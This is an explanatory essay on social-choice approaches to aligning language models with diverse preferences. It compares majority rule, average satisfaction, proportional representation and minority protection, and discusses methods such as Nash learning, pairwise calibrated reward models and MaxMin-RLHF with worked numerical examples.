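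Comparisons still can't fully reveal intensity, because the logistic curve flattens. A difference of 1.0 is ten times a difference of 0.1, but at β = 5 it moves the probability of a person's choice only about four times as far from 50% (49.3 points against 12.2). Pooled vote shares therefore understate strong preferences relative to weak ones.

Gölz and colleagues use this to build a population on which every method fails. Suppose 19.9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. At β = 5, the few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so the special answer gets 50% of the vote against each of the others. Every other pair also splits evenly, because nobody values those answers differently. The dataset therefore looks like a series of coin flips, whichever answer is special. With many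 answers to choose from, any method will almost always give an ordinary one. An ordinary answer averages 0.080 across the population, while the special answer averages 0.199, which is 2.48 times as much.

The ratio grows as the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority gets smaller to match. Its limit is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, this is 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933, or about 2.53. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if each comes from a different person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that choosing the pairs based on earlier answers doesn't help either.

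Asking each person for two comparisons can help. Suppose everyone in this population compares the special answer with two of the others, and their two choices are independent given their values. About 31% pick the special answer both times, compared with 25% for an ordinary answer, because the same fifth of people keep choosing the special one. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which kinds of people make up the population. They also mention asking people to choose the best of three responses and recording how long each choice takes, since the time can indicate how strongly someone feels.

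But this information helps only if a method uses it, and ordinary voting rules don't. Gölz and colleagues alter the population slightly so that the special answer narrowly loses every head-to-head vote. The 2.53 limit then applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to all the others, however many comparisons each person makes. To do better, a developer would sometimes have to favour an answer that loses every vote, which a supporter of majority rule would never accept.

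### What the training methods achieve

Nash learning reaches the 2.53 limit exactly, so no method that gets one comparison per person can offer a better guarantee. The proof relies on its policy getting at least half the vote against every rival, including the policy with the highest average satisfaction. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25, and its average slope from 0 to 5 is 0.0987. A weak preference can therefore count for at most 0.25/0.0987, or 2.53, times as much per unit of value as a strong one. So a policy that gets at least half the vote against a rival can fall short of that rival in value by at most the same factor.

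Nash learning follows majorities, but when developers have only single comparisons, it also offers the best worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction. Ordinary training can still do better on average in a particular case, as it does in the three-group example by giving B.

The guarantees for ordinary training are weaker and depend on whether a KL limit keeps the policy close to the starting model. With such a limit, the trained policy is compared with the best policy within the same distance of the starting model.

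| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.53 at β = 5, growing like β/2 | The same |
| Ordinary training | At most 6.42 at β = 5, and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the figure of 6.42. They proved that Borda's distortion is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). This bound is about 5.07 at β = 5 and is exactly twice the figure for Nash learning. Their proof assumes that people supply full rankings, so that every pair of answers counts equally. The same bound holds for the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Choosing the answer with the most first choices can be far worse, because it uses only each person's top choice. With enough answers, its distortion grows exponentially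 with β.

Alipour and Goyal also found that part of Nash learning's advantage comes from its ability to randomize among answers. When β is large, any rule that always picks a single answer and uses only vote margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about five eighths of β, compared with about half of β for Nash learning.

The exponential losses under a KL limit come from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model can give. A version of Gölz and colleagues' construction at β = 5 has three answers, D, E and F. Most people (97%) value F at 1, D at 0.2 and E at 0, while the other 3% value E at 1 and both D and F at 0. F appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as D or E, so the scores of D and E depend almost entirely on how they do against F. E wins 3.6% of its comparisons with F, thanks to the 3% who favor it, and D wins 3.2%.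 The reward model therefore scores E above D, although D's average value is 0.194 and E's is 0.03.

This would do no harm if the model could give F, which scores highest. But suppose the starting model rarely gives F and divides its output between D and E. A moderate KL limit then prevents the model from switching to F but lets it switch entirely to E, which is about six times worse than switching to D. If developers also choose the two responses in each pair together instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit at any given β.

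*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* shows that ordinary training can avoid this failure. When raters compare responses drawn from the starting model itself, and developers cap extreme rewards, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. If the responses come from a different source, the bound also grows with the logarithm of how much more often one source produces a response than the other. Developers are therefore fairly safe from the exponential case if they collect comparisons on their own model's outputs, but less protected if they reuse another model's comparison data.

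How bad a distortion of 2.53 would be in practice depends on how reliably people choose the response they prefer. Gölz and colleagues suggest imagining a rater who picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. That implies a β of about 4.6 and a guarantee of 2.34 for Nash learning. If people never chose against their preferences, there would be no guarantee, because a 51% majority might value its answer at 0.01 while the other 49% valued theirs at 1, and the comparisons would show only a narrow majority.

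Actual losses can be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, generated one comparison per person from them, and used the ratings to measure satisfaction. The comparisons always followed the ratings, which is the case with no guarantee. Even so, Nash learning's ratio for the worst-served of six overlapping groups averaged only 1.28. This is an easy test, since few people feel as strongly about a coffee as they might about an answer on abortion or immigration.

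### Groups that lose on every question

A more serious objection to both views is that, across many prompts, they can create a persistent minority, a group that gets its way on none of the questions it cares about. Suppose a model always gives the majority's answer to 100 questions, each of which divides people 51% to 49%. If the divisions are unrelated, a typical person gets their preferred answer about 51 times, and roughly 98% of people get it more than 40 times. If the same 51% agree on every question, they get their preferred answer all 100 times and the other 49% never do. Majority rule allows both outcomes because it decides each question separately.

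Counting how strongly people care helps some minorities. If 60% of people would each gain 0.3 from one answer and 40% would each gain 0.8 from the other, the minority's answer has the higher average. The students who need information about the Pell Grant are one such minority. But a minority whose members care no more than everyone else will lose just as often under average satisfaction as under majority rule. With several groups, switching rules may only change which group loses. If the three groups in the example divided the same way on every prompt, Group 2 would always get 0 under majority rule, while Group 3 would always get 0 under average satisfaction, down from 0.2 under majority rule.

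Such losses also appear in the coffee data. Compared with serving the four coffees equally often, the methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. The ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.12 under the equal mix, better than Nash learning's 1.28. Brodkey and colleagues reduced it to 1.08 by letting the policy depend on which groups a person belonged to. They also proved that this approach can give every group on a list the optimal guarantee at once, even if the groups overlap. The method needs more data when the smallest group is small, and it can protect only the groups on the list.

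Defenders of majority rule traditionally reply that coalitions shift. James Madison made a version of this argument in *Federalist No. 10* (1787), reasoning that a large republic contains so many interests that one majority is unlikely to dominate on everything. People who lose one vote can then expect to win others. The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues gives this reply some support. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, so the majority need not consist of the same people on every prompt. However, people whose choices leaned clearly to one side could lose repeatedly.

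The reply is also weaker for language models than for legislatures. A minority party can trade its votes on a matter it hardly cares about for support on one it cares about strongly. Raters cannot do this because each judges separate pairs of responses and never meets the others. Maximising average satisfaction over all prompts together would produce much the same result as these trades, but only if the developer knew how strongly people felt.

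Another reply is to accept that some groups may always lose, but limit what the majority can decide. Most democracies combine voting with constitutional rights, and a developer can likewise write rules that raters' comparisons cannot override, such as a ban on insulting a religious group even if most raters enjoy the joke. A supporter of majority rule can consistently accept such limits by treating majority rule as a way to choose among acceptable answers. The limits then need some other justification, since a majority that could set them could also remove them. A supporter of average satisfaction can justify a protection only if it raises the average in the long run, so a small group's claim to it depends on how it affects everyone else's satisfaction.

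The legal scholar Lani Guinier argued in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) that a fixed majority that wins every time has more power than its numbers justify, and that fairness may require the two sides to take turns. A legislature would need new voting rules for this, but a language model answers the same question many times and could give the minority's answer some of the time.

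## The view that its outputs should mirror the spread of opinion

If a model should sometimes give the minority's answer, its developers need a rule for how often. One such rule is proportional representation, under which a 51 to 49 split in opinion produces a 51 to 49 split in answers instead of 100 to 0. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this aim "distributional pluralism". Wu and Bodhwani point out that under this aim a model should keep giving the same answer if the population strongly agrees, and that a model that gives many different answers may still miss the ones people hold.

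### The case for proportion

Supporters compare the model to a legislature. Scriven and Kohli (2026) explain in *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* that proportional elections divide seats among factions by size, so that no group takes more than its share. John Stuart Mill, an early advocate of such elections, argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a minority must lose when a parliament votes, but that this is no reason to deny it members. A model that answers questions is closer to a speaker in the debate than to the final vote. People can hear different answers to a question about religion or taste without having to settle on one.

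Readers of an encyclopedia article on a disputed subject expect to find the main views, with more space for the more prominent ones, because many of them will read nothing else about it. A chatbot with millions of users is in a similar position, but if it gave only the majority's view, none of them would see a view that 49% of the public holds.

Scriven and Kohli also describe the traditional objection to proportional elections, that they can produce unstable governments and frequent elections with similar results. Italy, San Marino and Armenia have used "majority jackpot" systems, which ensure that some party always gets a majority of the seats. The objection has little force against a chatbot that only answers questions, because it doesn't have to make one decision for everyone. It has more force when a model has to make a single choice for a group, such as booking a restaurant for ten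 friends.

### Random dictatorship

The simplest way to achieve exact proportion is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and outputs that person's favourite. In the three-group example, it gives A 51% of the time, B 34% and C 15%. The table compares the value to each group of random dictatorship, always giving A, and always giving B.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
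|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Always B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

Unlike either fixed answer, random dictatorship gives every group something, but average satisfaction is 0.11 lower than with always giving B. It also gives people no reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if the rule picks that person. Allan Gibbard proved that very few rules have this property.

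The main weakness of random dictatorship is that it uses only people's first choices. Suppose half of people value X at 1 and Y at 0, the other half value X at 0 and Y at 1, and everyone values a compromise, Z, at 0.9. Random dictatorship never produces Z. It produces X half the time and Y the other half, which is worth 0.5 on average to each person.

### Why pairwise votes cannot reveal the shares

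Random dictatorship requires knowing each person's favourite answer, but raters in preference training usually compare two responses at a time. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind may not be enough to work out how many people rank each answer first.

Suppose half of a population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. The two halves of each population have opposite rankings, so every head-to-head vote is a tie. An exactly proportional policy gives each answer as often as people rank it first, so it would be half A and half C for the first population, and half B and half C for the second. A method that uses only the vote shares must produce the same policy for both populations, so its policy can't be exactly proportional for both. Kim and colleagues prove the same result with a different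 pair of populations.

The proof does not apply to richer data. A developer who asks people for their favourite among all three answers learns the shares directly. The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected this kind of data by having participants pick one response out of four. Linking comparisons made by the same person also helps, because everyone who picks A over B also picks A over C in the first population, and nobody does in the second.

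### An approximation from pairwise votes

Kim and colleagues looked for the best a method can do with pairwise votes alone. They propose two axioms, or conditions that a good rule should meet:

- Population-proportional alignment: an answer's probability, divided by the share of people who rank it first, never falls below some positive floor, α. Exact proportion means α = 1.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its ranking cannot push its favourite's probability above a cap that depends on the group's true size. The cap reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population.

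Without a KL penalty, ordinary training and Nash learning violate both axioms. The new method meets both, in three steps:

1. Estimate each answer's share of the vote against every other answer.
2. Keep the lowest of these shares for each answer.
3. Divide each by their total, and use the results as the model's probabilities.

The method works because people who rank an answer first vote for it in every contest, so an answer's first-choice share can't exceed its worst result. In the example, A's worst result is 51% (against C), B's is 34% (against A) and C's is 15% (against B). These limits add up to 100%, so each first-choice share must equal its limit. The method then gives the same output as random dictatorship, and no group can gain by misreporting.

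The votes leave more doubt in other populations. In the two populations with tied votes, each answer's limit is 50% and the limits total 150%, so the method gives each answer a third of the output. In the first of these, A should get half the output, so it receives two thirds of its due share. In general, every answer receives at least its due share divided by the total of the limits, and a developer can calculate this guarantee from the data. With M answers, no method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its due share in every population, which is 10% for 20 answers.

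Developers can also move the method towards majority rule by multiplying each limit by e^(c × limit) before the last step. With c = 10, the output in the example is 89% A, 11% B and less than 1% C. If there is a Condorcet winner, its share of the output approaches 100% as c grows.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They drew 100,000 comparisons from the rankings and measured how often people preferred each policy's choice to a random film. Ordinary training won 78% of the time and Nash learning 77%, but both had an α of 0. The proportional method won 60% of the time with an α of 0.49, so even the most under-represented film received about half its due. A group that misreported its preferences gained 6.1 percentage points on average under ordinary training and 1.2 under Nash learning. With c = 1, the group gained less than 0.1 points.

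The results for language models are weaker, and they show that a method that is exact in theory can fall far short of proportion when a neural network has to learn it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on simulated preferences among ten colours. The proportional method reached an α of only 0.09, against 0.00 for DPO, and its win rate over the original model was 62%, against 86% for DPO. In a second test, GPT-4.1 wrote responses for two invented groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups differed over whether the style should be friendly or unfriendly, α was 0.50 with the proportional method and 0.38 with DPO. When they differed over the level of expertise, the figures were 0.14 and 0.13. GPT-4.1 also classified the outputs, which added noise.

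### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first one higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 66% of raters prefer A to B, the reward models that score A higher must have 66% of the weight.

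In the example, three reward models are perfectly calibrated if each ranks the answers as a different group does and their respective weights are 51%, 34% and 15%. The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model and answers each request with one policy, chosen at random according to the weights. If the KL penalty is weak enough for each policy to settle on its top answer, the combined output matches random dictatorship. The developer doesn't need to know which group a rater belongs to, but does need several raters for each pair of answers.

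Calibration can't overcome the limits of pairwise data. For the populations with tied votes, a set built from the rankings ABC and CBA is perfectly calibrated, and so is one built from BAC and CAB. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any set that reproduces the votes, even if it doesn't match the groups behind them.

Their main guarantee is that, for any population, some set of k reward models has a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). To prove this, suppose k people are drawn at random, as in an opinion poll, and each is given a reward model that copies their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers one response to another, the share among the k people has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since random draws achieve this error on average, at least one set must do at least as well. With 25 reward models, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points,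 however large the population.

The theorem gives no method for finding such a set. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The researchers therefore build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, readjust the weights and repeat.

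They tested this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, one of which used other reward models in place of human raters. Sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward model that always picks one side could. The improvement tapered off at about six models. A single model that always picks one side is a fairly easy standard to beat, because it can never represent a 60 to 40 split. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can represent one if the difference between its scores is read as a probability.

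The reward models also differed less over opinions than the idea suggests. For the question "Is the bible based upon facts?", the researchers printed the top choices of five reward models. All five responses were cautious and neutral, though they varied in length, tone and how much they emphasised evidence or spiritual value. The candidate responses all came from one fine-tuned model, so the reward models could choose only among the views that model expressed.

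### Compressing many rankings into a few

A small set of reward models has to leave some rankings out, so developers need a standard for a fair selection. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to turn n people's rankings into k representative ones. A feature shared by at least t × n/k people must appear in at least t of the k rankings. They define three notions of proportionality, which differ in the feature that counts:

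- Positional proportionality: a particular answer is among the top one, top two and so on.
- Pairwise proportionality: one particular answer ranks above another.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: a particular set of answers fills the top places, in any order.

Their illustration uses the same three rankings as the groups in the running example. Two people rank the answers ABC, one ranks them BCA and one ranks them CAB. Two rankings must represent these four people, so any feature that two of them share must appear at least once. The first three rows show that each notion can hold without the others, and the last shows that all three can hold together.

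| Representative rankings | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACB and CBA | Yes | No | No |
| BAC and CAB | No | Yes | No |
| ABC and BAC | No | No | Yes |
| ABC and CAB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

BAC and CAB, for instance, reproduce every required head-to-head preference but never put A first, although half of the people do.

Positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions can be achieved for any rankings and any number of representatives, and the paper gives fast algorithms for both. For positional proportionality, the algorithm fills a table with one column per representative and one row per rank. It enters an answer again each time the number of people who rank it at least that high passes another multiple of n/k. It then rearranges the entries within each row so that every column contains each answer exactly once, which Hall's marriage theorem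 guarantees is possible.

For solid coalitions, the algorithm treats a ranking as a path through growing sets of answers, so ABC goes from {A} to {A, B} to {A, B, C}. Each of the n people sends k/n of a unit of flow along their path, for a total of k units. A standard theorem about networks shows that this fractional flow can be replaced with k whole paths that still visit every set as often as proportionality requires.

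Pairwise proportionality is not always achievable, but all three notions can hold together when preferences are single-peaked, meaning the answers fit on a line, such as left to right, and each person likes an answer less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Many political questions may be roughly like this. Preferences in the running example aren't single-peaked, because each of the three answers is some group's last choice, and the middle answer on a line can't be anyone's last choice.

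The representatives need not match any actual person. The paper gives a case in which none of the three notions is achievable if every representative ranking must be one that somebody submitted. The paper also assumes that everyone ranks all the answers, but most raters compare only a few pairs. Developers would still have to turn the chosen rankings into reward models that work on new prompts.

### What sampling does to the person who asks

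All these methods give proportional answers over many requests, but a user who asks once sees one answer. A user who gets C in the example cannot tell that 85% of people prefer something else. The random draw also does not depend on who is asking, so a person's chance of getting their own favourite is on average 40% (0.51² + 0.34² + 0.15²), lower than the 51% under majority rule. Someone who asks twice has a 60% chance of getting two different answers.

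Sampling can also produce combinations of views that nobody holds. Suppose two questions each divide people 51 to 49, with the same people on each side both times. A model that samples its answers separately will mix the two sides in about half of all conversations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a similar problem in models adapted to imitate demographic groups. A fine-tuned model matched the spread of answers to individual survey questions better than a model told which group to imitate, but it did worse at reproducing how the answers go together, which neither model did faithfully. Keeping one reward model for a whole conversation would help if its views are ones that people hold together. Pairwise calibration doesn't ensure this, because it checks each pair of responses separately.

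Another objection is that a proportional model would repeat factual errors. If 20% of people believed that the Sun orbits the Earth, the model would give that answer a fifth of the time. Supporters can reply that proportion applies only to matters of value and taste. But many disputes involve both facts and values, such as whether a higher minimum wage would help the poor. A rater's choice between two answers doesn't show whether the rater disliked the rejected answer's values or believed its facts were wrong.

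Rater mistakes cause the same problem. If everyone prefers the first response but raters pick the wrong one 10% of the time, the vote is 90 to 10, and a proportional model gives the worse response a tenth of the time. Majority rule would ignore these errors, so proportional methods depend much more on knowing how much of the disagreement is real.

If 5% of people endorse contempt for an ethnic group, strict proportion requires the model to express that contempt in 5% of its answers to the relevant questions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues partly remedy this by removing reward models that disagree with the public far more often than the best single reward model does. If the cut-off is eleven times the best model's disagreement rate and the set of reward models is perfectly calibrated, these outliers have at most 10% of the weight, and removing them changes any predicted vote share by at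 most 10 points. However, no reward model can disagree more than 100% of the time, so this cut-off removes nothing unless the best one disagrees with people less than about 9% of the time. The test also measures how unusual a view is rather than how harmful it is, so it could remove a small religion's harmless preferences and keep a widespread prejudice.

Supporters of proportion can instead exclude some answers in advance and divide the output among the rest, just as supporters of majority rule limit what a majority may decide. The shares then depend on who chooses the exclusions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues themselves doubt that a model should mirror the population on highly contested or sensitive issues. They think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer, though they warn that neutral wording can hide a bias and that too many refusals make a model less useful.

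### Proportion inside a single response

The best reply to the problem of the single user is to have each response describe several views on a disputed question and give each view space in proportion to its support. Every user then sees the same spread of opinion, and nobody gets an unpopular answer by chance.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) develops a way to mirror the spread of opinion using people's own words. The researchers collected free-text opinions from 100 participants. A language model wrote statements designed to win the agreement of particular subsets of participants, and predicted how much each participant would agree with any new statement. A voting rule then selected five statements to represent the participants' views in proportion. Because the model could write new statements, they could express common ground that no participant had put into words.

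The sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), limits total length and treats the words as a budget. It considers a population in which 90% hold one opinion and 10% the opposite. A weaker standard of fairness would allow a text to give the two opinions equal space, which the paper describes as highly misleading. Its stronger standard requires the majority opinion to get 90% of the space. By this standard, a 300-word response in the running example would give A 153 words, B 102 and C 45.

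Mirroring the spread of opinion differs from what *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls "Overton pluralism", where a response covers all the reasonable answers, regardless of how many people hold each one. Both approaches require someone to decide which views to include.

Proportion within a response suits questions that people ask to learn about a dispute, but a user who wants a poem, or comfort after a death, needs a response with one tone. A response that combines A, B and C is also in effect a fourth answer, so the earlier comparisons don't show how much people would value it. Group 1 might find it less useful than a clear statement of B.

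Giving each view space in proportion to its support does not guarantee it a fair hearing. A familiar view may need only a sentence, while an unfamiliar one may need a paragraph before readers can understand why anyone holds it. Under a strictly proportional rule, a view held by 1% of people would get three words of a 300-word answer. A model could avoid some of this difficulty by stating the percentages and explaining each view at whatever length it needs, but the space would then no longer be proportional.

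## The view that it should protect minorities

Under proportional representation, a group that makes up 1% of the population gets its preferred answer 1% of the time. A member of that group could object that they need a useful answer as much as anyone else does, whatever the size of their group. Minority protection instead sets a standard that applies to every group, and there are three versions of that standard:

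- Worst-off first, or maximin: make the satisfaction of the least satisfied group as high as possible.
- Guaranteed minimum: give every group at least a set level of satisfaction, and pursue some other aim above that level.
- Rights: rule out certain kinds of treatment altogether, whatever people vote for.

### Putting the worst-off group first

In the three-group example, the best single answer under maximin is C, because it is worth at least 0.4 to every group, while A is worth nothing to Group 2 and B nothing to Group 3. A mixture of about 15% A, 30% B and 55% C does better, giving every group 0.58.

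No policy can give all three groups more than 0.58. To see why, suppose the groups made up 53%, 21% and 26% of the population instead of 51%, 34% and 15%. All three answers, and every mixture of them, would then have the same average value of 0.58, so a policy that gave one group more than 0.58 would have to give another group less.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
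| Always B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Always C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Maximin mixture (15% A, 30% B, 55% C) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Minimum of 0.4 (60% B, 40% C) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The usual philosophical source for maximin is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. But Rawls thinks they have no basis for assuming an equal chance of being anyone. They also have to live with the result, so they should guard against the worst position. His difference principle therefore allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

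Rawls gives less support to a maximin chatbot than this suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that his theory is about the basic structure of society. A chatbot's answer to one prompt is very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists equal basic rights and liberties as the first of Rawls's two principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that maximin reasoning alone cannot justify the difference principle against "mixed conceptions", which protect basic liberties and guarantee an adequate social minimum. The worst position under a mixed conception is tolerable, so the choosers have less reason to guard against it above all else.

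Maximin protects whichever group is worst off, and that need not be a minority. If the model always gives C, the least satisfied group is Group 1, which is 51% of the population.

### Guaranteeing a minimum

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that differences above that level don't matter in themselves. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism. If 0.4 is enough in the example, and the developer maximises average satisfaction once every group has it, the model gives B 60% of the time and C 40%. Compared with the maximin mixture, Group 2 gains 0.22, Group 3 loses 0.18 and Group 1 gets almost the same.

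Somebody has to choose the minimum level, and no policy can guarantee everyone in this population more than 0.58. If the minimum is set higher, supporters need a way to rank policies that all fall short. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) notes that many authors, including some sufficientarians, reject the obvious method of counting how many people have enough. With a minimum of 0.6, that method would rank no policy above always giving B, which satisfies 85% of people, even though Group 3 would get nothing.

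*Projection Optimization* (2025) describes a method in which the developer sets a minimum target for each objective, and training moves the policy as close as possible to meeting all of them. A version for several groups gives each group its own targets and adds up the squared shortfalls. The paper also proves that the trained policy approaches the maximin policy as the targets approach the highest level that every objective can reach at once.

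### Rights that no vote can override

Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) describes rights as trumps that override ordinary appeals to the general good. Dworkin also argues that some preferences are about how other people should be treated, and that counting them gives prejudiced people a say in what others receive. In preference data, a rater expresses such a preference by marking down a helpful answer because it treats a gay couple as an ordinary family. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly argues that people's preferences are evidence about how a model should behave but not the final standard, because majority preferences can conflict with individual liberty or the protection of minorities.

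A right removes answers from the list of candidates. Suppose A insults Group 2, and a rule forbids insults. Of the two remaining answers, B has 85% support and the higher average value, so both majority rule and average satisfaction would always give B. Group 2 is now very well served, but Group 3 still gets nothing. Rights therefore don't guarantee that anyone is satisfied, but a developer can enforce them without knowing how large each group is or how much it values each answer. It is difficult to agree on which rights to protect, since one group's protection from insult may limit another group's freedom to criticise a religion. Amartya Sen also proved that even modest individual rights can conflict with preferences that everyone shares.

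### MaxMin-RLHF

The best-known training method for maximin comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They begin by proving that a single reward model must fail some groups when the groups' preferences differ enough. Because pooled training fits the average of everyone's choices, a group whose choices differ from that average needs different reward parameters. The gap between the two sets of parameters is at least a constant times

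ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the data, ε is the same for both, but 1 − η is 0.2 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority, so the minimum error is four times as large for the minority. The proof then shows that a policy trained on the wrong reward must be worse for the group than the group's best policy.

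The paper calls this an impossibility result, but the result compares the trained model with a policy made for one group alone. In the running example, each group's best policy is worth 1.0 to that group, and no shared policy can give all three groups 1.0. Learning several reward models gives the developer the information needed to decide which groups get less than their best policy would give them, but it doesn't remove the conflict, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge.

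Their method first has to find the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable. It then retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The policy is then trained to maximise

(lowest average score among the groups) − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

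At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy using that group's reward model.

In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were fairly easy to reconcile, because a positive review can also be short.

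The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating raters from pairs of groups with opposed preferences. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won by each group's standards.

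| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, larger group | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Pair 1, smaller group | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Pair 2, larger group | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Pair 2, smaller group | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Pair 3, larger group | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Pair 3, smaller group | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF helped the smaller groups a good deal without clearly hurting the larger ones. However, the paper describes learning the groups from evenly divided raters, so the middle column is probably the fairer comparison, and it shows a much smaller advantage. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points mean little.

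Small groups are a further problem because their reward models have little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. As the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.673 to 0.590, compared with 0.808 for a policy trained on the true rewards. The paper's method learns the features that all groups care about from everyone's data, and uses each group's own data only to weight those features. At a 1% share, this raised the minority's score to 0.687. On mathematics problems, the method also helped minorities of 10% or less, but it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority was 15% or 20%.

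### Group-robust training

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO. They measure how badly the policy predicts each group's choices and minimise the error for the worst-predicted group. Each group's weight grows with its accumulated error, so training concentrates on the groups whose choices the policy has predicted badly. They tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved accuracy for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the differences between countries.

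*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) changes the standard for a good response during training. A common algorithm compares each response's score with the average of a batch of responses. The paper's version compares it with the average score that the same preference group's responses have received throughout training. If one group's responses usually score 0.8 and another's 0.3, a response that scores 0.4 counts as good for the second group.

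On a task where Qwen3-8B predicted which film a person would watch next, this raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed only slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. A rival method that infers each user's preferences reached almost the same accuracy, 75.3%, but widened the gap to 23.2 points.

In both papers, the model receives information about which group it is answering, so it can give different groups different answers. This is close to personalisation, and easier than finding one policy for everyone.

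When one answer has to serve everyone, the choice between the average and the worst-off may matter less if the model can write a good compromise. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had a model write statements that groups of four or five people in the UK might all accept. The model wrote 16 candidates and picked one using predictions of how much each person would agree. People's actual agreement did not reliably differ between picking the highest predicted average and picking the highest predicted minimum, either on average or for the strongest dissenter. The two rules differ sharply in the running example because the model can only choose among A, B and C.

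### How a small group can steer the output

A policy can do best on average while neglecting a small group entirely. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows this with an example in which preferences are divided into a common region and a rare, difficult one. Maximising the average favours a policy that neglects the rare region whenever that region has less than half the probability. The worst-case objective favours a policy that serves the rare region, but it would do so even if that region contained only one person in a million.

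The maximin mixture in the running example doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. Suppose Group 3 shrinks to 0.1% of the population, with Group 1 at 60% and Group 2 at 39.9%. Always giving B would now average 0.82, but maximin still gives every group 0.58, so protecting one person in a thousand lowers the average by 0.24.

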